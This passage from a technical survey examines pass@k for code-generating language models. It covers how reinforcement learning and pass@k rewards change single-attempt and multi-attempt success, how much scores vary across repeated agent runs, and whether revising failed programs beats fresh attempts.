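Drawing k samples together has become more efficient than making k separate requests, especially when the prompt is long. All k samples share a prompt, but ordinary inference software reloads the stored prompt data for each one. Brown's thesis describes Hydragen, a method that loads the data once for the whole batch and produces the same output. It increased throughput by up to ten times over competing software. An agent can also search the codebase for relevant files once and share the result among all its attempts.

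### How reinforcement learning moves pass@1 and pass@k

Developers can also use the computation for training, so that users need fewer attempts. However, reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model has p = 0.1 on each of two tasks, and training changes this to 0.9 on one and zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@k can never exceed 50%, and the original model overtakes the trained one at k = 7.

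In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their starting models at small k, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. This happened in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The clearest figures come from a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested on 821 others.

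| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the drop in pass@256 in this experiment came from training for too long. The first 150 steps raised pass@1 on the test problems by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. During those later steps, pass@1 kept rising on the training problems, so the model was mostly learning things that did not carry over to new ones.

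Yue and colleagues compared a Qwen2.5-7B model before and after training on 12,000 programming problems. Of the LiveCodeBench tasks numbered 400 to 450, the original model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20. The trained version solved one new task but failed four that the original had solved. Some of this difference may be luck, because a model that solves a task on 1% of attempts still has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row.

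They concluded that this kind of training doesn't give a model new reasoning abilities and only makes it use its existing ones more efficiently. As evidence, they showed that the original model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two mathematics problems. The likely reason is that the model rarely succeeds on the hardest tasks during training. When p = 0.5%, only 4% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct program, so there is seldom anything to reward. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, avoids this problem, and in their tests it raised the whole pass@k curve.

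Other researchers found that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved problems that its starting model had failed in all 64 attempts, 30 in one version of LiveCodeBench and 23 in another. Failing 64 times does not prove that p is zero, since a model with p = 0.5% on a task would do so 73% of the time. But *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that the starting model failed some of these problems in all of 1,024 attempts. In the same paper, the experiment was repeated with a stronger starting model, and the trained model solved more than ten problems in each version that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts.

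*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) helps reconcile the two sets of results. It tracked the problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable, but as training continued, a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so total pass@256 fell. This fits Yue and colleagues' table, where the losses grew with longer training.

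Agents may benefit more from RL because they can learn new ways to use their tools. On one category of tasks in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, the trained agent was slightly worse than the original at k = 1 (33.5% against 36.3%), but overtook it at about k = 4 and led by 4 points at k = 64. This is the reverse of the pattern Yue and colleagues found. The paper concludes that the trained agent can solve tasks the original could not solve with any number of attempts, but a lead at k = 64 does not establish this.

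*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports results with two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software. With one scaffold, reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 41.9% to 44.3% and pass@4 from 55.2% to 57.4%. With the other, both rose by about a point. The gap between one attempt and four hardly changed. The developers had excluded the tasks that were hardest for the model, those where no attempt earned a reward above 0.5, because they made training unstable.

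*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) concludes that a crossover shows how training has moved success between tasks, and doesn't mark an absolute limit on what the original model can do. It also points out that most of these studies compare single estimates of pass@k without statistically testing whether the curves cross. The dispute matters less to someone who can run only three or ten attempts, because most of the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found occur at higher k, and the trained model is better before the curves cross.

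### Training for several attempts

A developer who expects users to draw many samples can train the model for pass@k directly. Ordinary training rewards every correct program in a group of samples. Pass@k training rewards the group as a whole if any program in it is correct, and credits a program only if the group would have failed without it. A program therefore gets all the credit if it is the only correct one in its group, and none if another is also correct. This shifts training towards tasks that the model rarely solves.

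A refinement, PKPO, applies the same rule to every possible subgroup of k programs and averages the results. In a group of eight programs with k = 4, a program that is the only correct one receives a credit of 1/2. If three are correct, each receives 1/7, so a correct program still earns some credit when others are also correct.

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec and colleagues compared these rewards with their own, which adds a bonus for varied programs. They trained three models on each of three coding benchmarks. The table shows the average percentage-point change from the original models.

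| Training reward | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct program | +9.5 | +11.5 | +10.6 |
| pass@k of the whole group | +4.5 | +11.3 | +12.4 |
| PKPO | +7.2 | +14.9 | +15.5 |
| Correctness plus variety | +16.4 | +19.7 | +17.3 |

Even the ordinary reward raised pass@100 here, so reinforcement learning on code does not always reduce coverage at large k. The two pass@k rewards traded some pass@1 for a higher pass@100. The variety bonus did best in every column, but much of its lead comes from MBPP, which scores each task with three tests. On MBPP, Qwen3-4B reached a pass@1 of 93.2% with the variety bonus, versus 72.4% with the ordinary reward. On CodeContests, its scores were 17.8% and 16.8%, and for another model, Olmo3-7B, the ordinary reward was slightly ahead.

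Variety among samples helps only when the programs are also correct. When Le Bronnec and colleagues rewarded variety alone, the programs became more different but stopped working. Raising the temperature also worked less well than training with a variety bonus. It increased the ordinarily trained model's pass@100 on MBPP to 92.4% but lowered its pass@1, while the model trained with the bonus reached a pass@100 of 99.3%.

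### Training on the results of a search

A search shows which of the model's own candidates work, in addition to producing a program to submit. *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DuST, a method that trains the model on this information so that a single attempt comes closer to the accuracy of the search.

The model writes 64 programs for each of about 10,000 contest problems, and a sandbox runs them all against tests. The researchers divide the programs into groups of four and keep the roughly 37,000 groups that contain both correct and incorrect programs. The model then reads a problem and its four programs, without the test results, and ranks the programs from best to worst. Its reward is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that it puts in the right order, and it gets no reward at any stage for writing a correct program. If only one program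 is correct and the model ranks it second, two of the three pairs are in order and the reward is 2/3.

It nevertheless became better at writing them. The table shows results on a 2025 version of LiveCodeBench. "Best of 4" means the model writes four programs and submits the one it ranks highest, so the score is the accuracy of the submitted program, not pass@4.

| Model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Best of 4, before | Best of 4, after |
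|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 65.4% | 68.5% | 68.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.7% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 41.1% | 42.5% | 43.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 45.8% | 49.1% | 55.0% | 59.4% |

For the first two models, one attempt after training was almost as accurate as the best of four before training. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, training closed only about a third of that initial gap between one attempt and the best of four. Search was still useful after training. In all four models, the best of four beat a single attempt by a wider margin than before, partly because the models had become better at judging candidates. Best-of-4 accuracy depends on both the candidates and the judging, so it cannot be used to determine whether coverage increased.

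Jiao and colleagues also tested where the improvement came from. Ordinary supervised training on a stronger model's rankings made Qwen3-30B-Thinking better at judging programs but left its pass@1 at 65.4%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct programs raised pass@1 to 67.1%, compared with 68.3% for ranking in the same experiment. They attribute ranking's advantage to the extra information gained by comparing several programs. A group with two correct and two incorrect programs gives four comparisons, while a test result shows only whether one program passed.

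DuST's training takes about 640,000 programs and a reinforcement learning run, but the developer does this only once. A best-of-4 search requires four attempts and a round of judging every time someone uses it. DuST is therefore most attractive for a model that will handle many tasks. A user can still run a search on the tasks where a single attempt isn't reliable enough.

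## How large and how reliable the gain from three attempts is

Many users can afford three attempts at a task, but few will pay for hundreds. With recent models, using hidden tests to select the best of three attempts adds roughly 4 to 20 percentage points to the score. This gain depends on random variation between attempts, which also makes scores vary between runs, so a small improvement from a search may be luck.

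### Reported gains

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus's study of randomness, cited earlier for its five-attempt gains, tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) ran 38 models with one scaffold. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) gave four models 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) used 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for simulating how structures bend, stretch and vibrate.

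In the table, a run means one attempt at every task. Hidden tests do the choosing in every row.

| System | Tasks | Runs | pass@1 | pass@3 | Gain in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 500, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 76.2% | 81–85% | 4–9 | Gupta and colleagues |
| Devstral-2 on nano-agent | 500, SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 63.5% | 71–75% | 8–11 | Bjarnason and colleagues |
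| DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | 500, SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 34.4% | 46–50% | 11–16 | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Devstral-2 on R2E-Gym | 500, SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 34.9% | 50–55% | 15–20 | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 65% | 74% | 9 | Mehta |
| GPT-5 | 50, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 44% | 58% | 14 | Mehta |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17, finite elements | 5 | 54.1% | 70.6% | 16.5 | Hamdi and colleagues |
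| Gemini 4 Argon | 17, finite elements | 5 | 82.4% | 95.9% | 13.5 | Hamdi and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra with a separate tester | 17, finite elements | 5 | 92.9% | 97.6% | 4.7 | Hamdi and colleagues |

The ranges are calculated from other published values. Qwen3.6 27B has a pass@2 of 80.5%, and a third attempt can't add more on average than the second did, so its pass@3 is at most 84.8%. For the Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview rows, pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 together limit how many tasks the agent can have solved once, twice and so on in ten attempts.

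These gains are upper limits for a search that has to choose among its attempts without the hidden tests. The finite element figures are also sensitive to single tasks, each worth 5.9 points. Hamdi and colleagues found that letting Claude Opus 5 run and revise its code raised its pass@3 from 90.6% to 96.5%. One task, computing the shape functions of a triangular plate element, accounts for 5.3 points of that gain. The model never solved it in a single response but solved it in two of five trials when it could run and revise its code.

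Models with similar pass@1 scores can gain different amounts from three attempts. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on answering questions about codebases, writing tests and reorganising code, with three trials on each of 284 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass@1 of 34.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 31.6%, but their pass^3 scores, the share of tasks solved in all three trials, were 22.9% and 14.4%. Sonnet was therefore less consistent. These figures imply that pass@3 is higher than pass@1 by at least 6.0 percentage points for Opus and 8.6 for Sonnet.

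### What changes when the same agent runs again

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's score varies across repeated runs. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (the same model with further training for coding agents) and Devstral-2, a coding model with 123 billion parameters. Each model worked in two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent that the researchers wrote and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. Testing each combination at two temperatures made twelve configurations. The researchers ran each configuration ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

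The table gives the mean score, the standard deviation between runs, and the lowest and highest of the ten scores, all in percent.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 (15.0–17.2) | 16.4 ± 1.2 (14.4–18.0) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 (21.4–26.4) | 22.3 ± 1.8 (19.8–25.2) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 (28.8–32.4) | 20.4 ± 1.0 (18.2–21.4) |
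| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 (31.6–37.0) | 19.2 ± 1.5 (17.0–21.6) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 (61.8–65.0) | 63.8 ± 1.6 (60.6–66.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 (32.2–37.0) | 35.4 ± 1.7 (32.0–37.8) |

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A single run of Devstral-2 on nano-agent at temperature 0 could have scored anywhere from 60.6% to 66.6%. The standard deviation is a better guide to the error in one score, because the gap between best and worst tends to widen with more runs. For ten runs, that gap is typically about three standard deviations.

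Temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation in any of the six pairs. Runs at temperature 0 can differ, though in theory they should be identical, because rounding in computer arithmetic depends on the order of the operations. That order can change with the hardware and with the other requests that a server processes at the same time. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points on nano-agent and 15 on R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's scores hardly changed.

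Attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0. In one example, Qwen3-32B was asked to make a page-handling class in the Django web framework work in a loop. Two attempts at temperature 0 shared their first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

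Running each task five times shows how many tasks depend on this kind of luck. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 (at least one success) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (all five successful) of 15.5%, so 37% of tasks had both successes and failures. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the three scores were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%, so 27% of tasks had mixed results.

### Why a larger gain means a noisier score

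On one task, an attempt scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of this score is p(1 − p). A run averages the scores over N tasks. If the tasks are fixed and the attempts are independent, then

`variance of a single-run score = average of p(1 − p), divided by N`

A second attempt helps only when the first fails and the second succeeds, which also has probability p(1 − p). Averaged over the tasks, this is pass@2 − pass@1, so

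`variance of a single-run score = (pass@2 − pass@1) / N`

Tasks that an agent solves on some attempts but not others produce both the gain from a second attempt and the noise in the score, while tasks that it always or never solves contribute to neither.

Suppose pass@2 is 9 points above pass@1 on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The variance of a single run's score is then 0.09/500, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The variances of two independent runs add, so the standard deviation of their difference is 1.9 points. Two runs of the same agent will differ by more than 1.96 times this, or 3.7 points, about one time in twenty. If two systems each ran only once, the difference between them has to be at least that large to be significant at the 95% level.

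The formula agrees well with the measurements. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, the published scores put the gap between one attempt and two at 7.5 to 10.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4; Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5. For Devstral-2, the formula gives 1.0 to 1.2 on nano-agent and 1.4 to 1.6 on R2E-Gym, and they measured 1.1 and 1.5. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter. If something such as a server fault had affected whole runs, the measured values would tend to be higher than predicted.

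The noise can also be calculated from pass@3 and pass^3, because

`pass@3 − pass^3 = average of 3p(1 − p) = 3 × (pass@2 − pass@1)`

On Hamdi and colleagues' 17 tasks, Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1% when it could run and revise its code. The standard deviation is therefore 6.2 points for one run and still 2.8 points for the average of five runs.

More consistent agents produce steadier scores. Qwen3.6 27B's gap of 4.3 points on SWE-bench Verified gives a standard deviation of 0.9, so two single runs need to differ by only 2.6 points to be told apart. But a standard deviation estimated from three runs is unreliable and can fall anywhere from about a sixth of the true value to almost twice it. *SWE-Touch* (2026) lists standard deviations from 0.8 to 3.5 points for nine models on the same benchmark, each estimated from three runs. The models ranked third to sixth in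 that comparison scored within 1.7 points of each other, too close for three runs to separate.

The margin of error is wider for claims about new tasks, as it was in Milletarì and Kundu's simulation. For Qwen3.6 27B's average over five runs, the 95% margin is about 0.8 points for these 500 tasks and about 3.4 points for similar tasks outside the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues calculated their intervals over all 2,500 attempts, which gives a margin of about 1.7 points if the attempts are treated as independent. This margin is too wide for comparing agents on the same 500 tasks and too narrow for predicting performance on new ones.

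*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes measuring consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from differences between attempts at the same task. The share is about 76% for Qwen3.6 27B and about 60% for DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym. When it is higher, a second attempt can improve results less.

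### How many runs a claim needs

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference a researcher wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 95% level, each system needs

`runs = 15.7 × (pass@2 − pass@1) / (N × d²)`

with scores and differences written as fractions, so that two points is 0.02. This is Bjarnason and colleagues' formula with the variance replaced by the gap. The table applies it to 500 tasks, assuming that both systems are equally noisy.

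| pass@2 − pass@1 | Standard deviation of one run | Runs to detect 1 point | Runs to detect 2 points | Runs to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.9 | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 points | 1.3 | 29 | 8 | 2 |
| 13 points | 1.6 | 41 | 11 | 2 |

Detecting a two-point difference thus takes about eight runs of each system in the middle case. Bjarnason and colleagues, using their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, recommend nine runs for a two-point difference and 36 for a one-point difference. With four runs of each system, an observed difference of two points would just reach significance, but a researcher would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Small benchmarks need far more runs. On the 17 finite element tasks, detecting a two-point difference between agents as noisy as Claude Opus 5 would take about 150 runs of each.

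The gains from three attempts on SWE-bench Verified are well above this noise. When pass@3 and pass@1 come from the same attempts, pass@3 can't be lower, so chance affects only the size of the gain. A real search can select the wrong attempt, so its gain may be zero or negative. Three of the four best-of-four gains that Jiao and colleagues measured before training were between 2.0 and 3.3 points, and the fourth was 9.2 points. If these gains came from single runs on 500 tasks with a nine-point gap, only the largest could be distinguished from luck.

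Repeating a search is expensive. Running a single-attempt baseline eight times and a three-attempt search eight times takes 32 attempts per task, or 16,000 for the whole benchmark. At the average costs Mehta reports, this would cost about $10,000 with GPT-5 ($0.62 per attempt) or $52,000 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet ($3.26 per attempt).

When a search picks one of three independent attempts, researchers can measure its gain with fewer runs by using the same attempts for the baseline. They compare the chosen program's score with the average score of all three, so a lucky set of attempts raises both. For a perfect choice at a task with p = 0.5, this lowers the variance of the measured gain from 0.36 to 0.07. Using separate attempts for the baseline would take about five times as many runs to reach the same precision.

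More runs do not correct for differences in how two systems were tested. Moving Devstral-2 from R2E-Gym to nano-agent raised its score by 29 points, more than any gain from three attempts in the table. Gupta and colleagues found that agents could read later project history in the public version of SWE-Bench Pro. Removing that history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6%. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, lifting the time and memory limits added 5 to 10 points. A search should therefore be compared with a baseline that uses the same scaffold, limits and task files, not with a score from another leaderboard.

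### Agents that are consistently wrong

An agent can give consistent results because it keeps making the same mistake. Mehta ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks, ten from each of five Python projects. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, but only 44% of its patches passed the hidden tests. On 19 tasks, all five of its patches failed. This also happened on 33 tasks for Llama 4 Maverick, 7 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which more often stopped without submitting anything.

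These tasks limit what a few extra attempts can achieve. GPT-5 solved 31 of the 50 tasks at least once, so its pass@5 was 62%, only four percentage points above its pass@3. More attempts might solve some of the rest, but for every model, either all five attempts passed or none did on most tasks.

One failure concerned Astropy, an astronomy library that silently converted a certain kind of array when a user added it to a table. The correct fix removes the four lines that do the conversion, but Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that this behavior would change in future. It did this in all five attempts, each taking 30 to 50 steps. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps. A user who saw five similar patches might take the agreement as a sign that they were right.

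Mehta concludes that the agents repeatedly misread the same issues, because the failed patches for a task resembled each other much more than patches for different tasks did. This is weak evidence, because any two patches for one task are likely to edit the same file and use the same names. Comparing the failed patches with correct patches for the same task would be more informative.

Flaws in the benchmark may also explain some of the failures. Eight of the 50 tasks went unsolved by every model in every attempt, and OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model had trouble with. Gupta and colleagues name two Astropy tasks in the benchmark where the setup of the test environment makes correct patches fail. If an agent solves such a task correctly in five attempts, all five are marked as failures.

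Mehta also tried to prevent misreadings by changing the prompt. Asking the agent to explain the bug before editing changed Claude's score from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. GPT-5 scored 44.0% when asked to write a failing test first. Mehta takes this as evidence that a whole class of such prompts doesn't work. But with 50 tasks and five runs, only a change of about 5 to 7 points in GPT-5's score would have stood out from the noise, so the experiment could easily have missed a two-point improvement.

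## Revising a program from feedback, compared with starting again

Independent attempts share no information, so a fifth attempt can repeat the mistake of the first four, as Claude's did on the Astropy task. Sequential revision can avoid this by building on the failed program, but a model that has just read a wrong program tends to write another one like it. In many comparisons with equal budgets, a fresh attempt has done at least as well as a revision.

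### The revision loop

The software first runs a candidate program on the visible tests. If the program fails, the software prompts the model for a corrected version, supplying the task, the failed program and feedback, which may be an error message, a failed test or a written diagnosis. This repeats until a program passes every visible test or the budget runs out.

*Selective Left-Shift* (Samaraweera, Supun and Perera, 2026) uses this loop to produce training examples in Julia, a language for scientific computing. If a program fails to compile or crashes, the model receives the error message. If it runs but gives wrong answers, the model receives one failed test with the expected and actual outputs. In the paper's worked example, the model has to add up the digits of a number. Its first program strips off the last digit for as long as the number is above zero, and fails all four tests. Its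 second program takes the absolute value, converts it to text and adds up the digits, and it passes.

The paper attributes the first failure to negative numbers and modular arithmetic, but the printed loop gives the right answer for three of the four test inputs (123, 0 and 1000). A more likely cause is a name mismatch, since the first program defines `sum_digits` but the tests call `sum_of_digits`. A count of failed tests doesn't reveal this, but Julia's error message would have named the missing function.

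Three methods made revision popular in 2023, each with a different kind of feedback. Self-Debugging gave the model the results of running its code. This feedback could be a simple error message, an explanation of the code or a trace of the unit tests (Arimbur, 2026, *How Many Tries Does It Take?*). In Self-Refine, the model criticised its own output and then rewrote it. Reflexion had the model write a reflection after a failed try and read it before the next one.

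Researchers usually compared methods that revise a program from feedback with a single attempt. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) objects that this comparison credits the feedback with all the gains from extra attempts, including those the attempts would have produced without feedback.

### Repair against fresh attempts at equal cost

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* by counting every program in a search, both first drafts and repairs, and comparing the success rate with pass@k for the same number of fresh programs. They tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on APPS, a collection of interview and contest problems.

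The result depended on how the search divided its budget between drafts and repairs. For GPT-4 on APPS, ten drafts with one repair each (up to 20 programs) solved 1.05 times as many tasks as 20 fresh programs. Two drafts with ten repairs each (up to 22 programs) solved 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh ones. GPT-3.5 gained only slightly on APPS, and only when it started from many drafts. The same tests were used to give feedback, end the search and score the result, so these figures measure coverage rather than the accuracy of submitted programs.

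Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models were poor at working out what was wrong. When a stronger model wrote the diagnosis, the weaker model's repairs beat both its own unaided repairs and fresh samples at every budget. They also asked 16 people to diagnose 40 failed GPT-4 programs, then had GPT-4 attempt repairs from each diagnosis. The table shows the share of repairs that passed the tests.

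| Difficulty | GPT-4's diagnosis | Human diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Overall | 33.3% | 52.6% |

On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 diagnoses were wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. GPT-4 could therefore make many repairs that it could not work out on its own.

Verma separated the effect of feedback from the effect of seeing a failed program. The experiment tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP+, with up to eight retries after a failed first program. One retry prompt was a placebo that included the failed program but no feedback beyond the fact that it was wrong.

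| What the retry prompt added | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and the failed test | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request for a diagnosis first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Revising from a failed test raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points over no retries, while fresh attempts raised it by 18.3. The test output added at most 2.6 points over the placebo, and this gain was not statistically significant at any model size.

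Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models shown their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. Adding solved programs from other tasks to the prompt had no measurable effect, so prompt length does not explain the loss. The loss had almost disappeared at 7 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about much larger models.

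Arimbur's results for larger models are more favourable to revision. With five attempts per HumanEval problem, Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% by repair and 90.9% by fresh sampling, and Llama 4 Scout solved 89.6% by repair and 86.0% by fresh sampling. Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% with either method, while the small Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh samples (79.9% against 76.8%). The largest of these differences is six problems. Repair also used a temperature of 0, while fresh sampling used 0.8.

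The paper reports that repair used fewer tokens than fresh sampling for every model, and less than half as many for the 70-billion-parameter model. But fresh sampling used about the same number of tokens for every model, however many problems the model solved on the first try, which suggests that the count includes all five programs for every problem. Repair stopped at the first success. If fresh sampling had stopped there too, it would have used roughly 70,000 tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 112,000 for repair.

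### Three explanations for the gap

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) investigated why fresh attempts do better. They used 167 questions from version 5 of LiveCodeBench, 74 of them hard. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller Qwen models (7 and 14 billion parameters) trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote up to eight programs per question.

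In the parallel condition, the programs were written independently. The software ran them on the public tests and on extra tests written by Gemini, then submitted the one that passed the most. In the sequential condition, it submitted the last program in a chain. Each later prompt in the chain contained either the latest program or all the earlier ones, along with a request to answer again or to find and fix problems, or the errors from the public tests.

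Parallel sampling did better than revising from feedback for all three models. Gemini's results improved with more rounds of revision when the prompt included only the latest program, but not when it included all the earlier ones too. The two smaller models gained little from more rounds.

With parallel sampling, the software can choose among eight programs, while the answer from a chain is its last program. Gu and colleagues had the software choose from all the programs in a chain in the same way. This narrowed the gap, because in some chains a wrong program had replaced a correct one, but it did not close it. When they used the hidden tests to choose, the gap widened, so the chains were also less likely to contain a correct program.

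A chain's prompt grows with each program, but distraction from long prompts probably doesn't explain why chains did worse than parallel sampling. Chains that kept only the latest program also did worse, although their prompts were about as short as those for parallel sampling. When Gu and colleagues put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of each question, Gemini's accuracy stayed between 61.2% and 63.2%, compared with 62.2% without the extra code.

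In the same experiment, using the hidden tests to choose the best of eight programs raised accuracy from 62.2% to 77.8%. The 77.8% is therefore pass@8, not the accuracy of submitted programs.

A model that sees its earlier programs may stop looking for different ones. Gemini used fewer thinking tokens as its chains of attempts grew, averaging under 2,000 by the end when the prompt included every earlier answer. Pairs of programs from the same chain were also more alike, averaging about 0.96 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.88 for pairs written independently. On one question, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program in its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, after receiving the same error each time.

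Gu and colleagues favour this third explanation because the other two failed their tests and because of a further experiment, in which they drew several independent programs from a prompt containing earlier solutions. Including these solutions raised pass@1, but with more draws the original prompt did better. Reinforcement learning can likewise raise pass@1 while reducing the benefit of further attempts.

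In a last experiment, the chains also received error messages from the hidden tests. Sequential sampling then caught up for Gemini and the 14-billion-parameter model, but not for the smaller one. This suggests that lack of exploration isn't the only cause, and that chains also fall behind because they rely on errors. Such a chain has to stop once its program passes the public tests, even if the program is wrong, like candidate C for `get_positive`. Errors from the hidden tests let it continue, but a real user doesn't have them.

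### When revision should win

A revision is worthwhile if it is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt with the same compute. That fresh attempt's chance of success is usually well below pass@1, because the model only needs another attempt on tasks it has just failed.

Revision should have a greater advantage over starting again when the error message helps locate the mistake. Across the seven models Arimbur tested, repair fixed about 77% of HumanEval programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with syntax errors, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. Feedback is especially useful for mistakes that fresh attempts would repeat. In a small trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash at first failed all 50 LiveCodeBench problems, partly because of the required input and output format, and then solved eight through repair.

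A model may also have to learn how to use the feedback. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to recover from failed patches. After a failure, the software restored the original code and gave the model its failed patch and the test output. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, with one retry per failed task.

| Model | Solved at first attempt | Failures solved by revision | Failures solved by a fresh attempt |
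|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.9% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| Trained to recover | 41.7% | 19.0% | 17.0% |

For the model trained to recover, showing it only its failed patch lowered the success rate from 17.0% to 15.7%, and adding the test output raised it to 19.0%. This fits Verma's account of anchoring, except that the test output more than offset the drop. The differences are small, and each percentage comes from roughly 900 to 1,100 failures, so the difference between revision and a fresh attempt could have a standard error of up to 1.8 points. The feedback also came from the benchmark's own tests, which an agent repairing real software would not have.

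The case for revising nearly correct programs is less certain. Olausson and colleagues suggest that generating many drafts helps because one of them is more likely to be close to a solution. Verma found that seeing a failed program lowered performance by 13.8 points for a model that initially solved 20% of tasks, but by only 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. Better models presumably write better failed programs, but neither study measured how close any program was to being correct. Olausson and colleagues also found that tasks with high repair rates tend to be easy to solve from scratch. Candidate B is one character away from a correct `get_positive`, but a model that wrote it would probably get the function right on another try.

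For long agent runs, revising seems better than restarting because, as *SWE-TRACE* (2026) points out, each new attempt at repairing real software may need many tool calls and a long context. Letting one run continue can improve results. The agent in *SWE-Master* (2026) reached a 61.4% success rate when its developers raised the limit from 25 rounds of interaction to 150. But *SWE-Lego* (2026) found little benefit beyond about 140 rounds, because agents in very long runs were usually stuck retrying approaches that didn't work. A compromise is to restart from partway through an earlier run. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reports that this cost up to 17.4% less than independent runs and solved more tasks.

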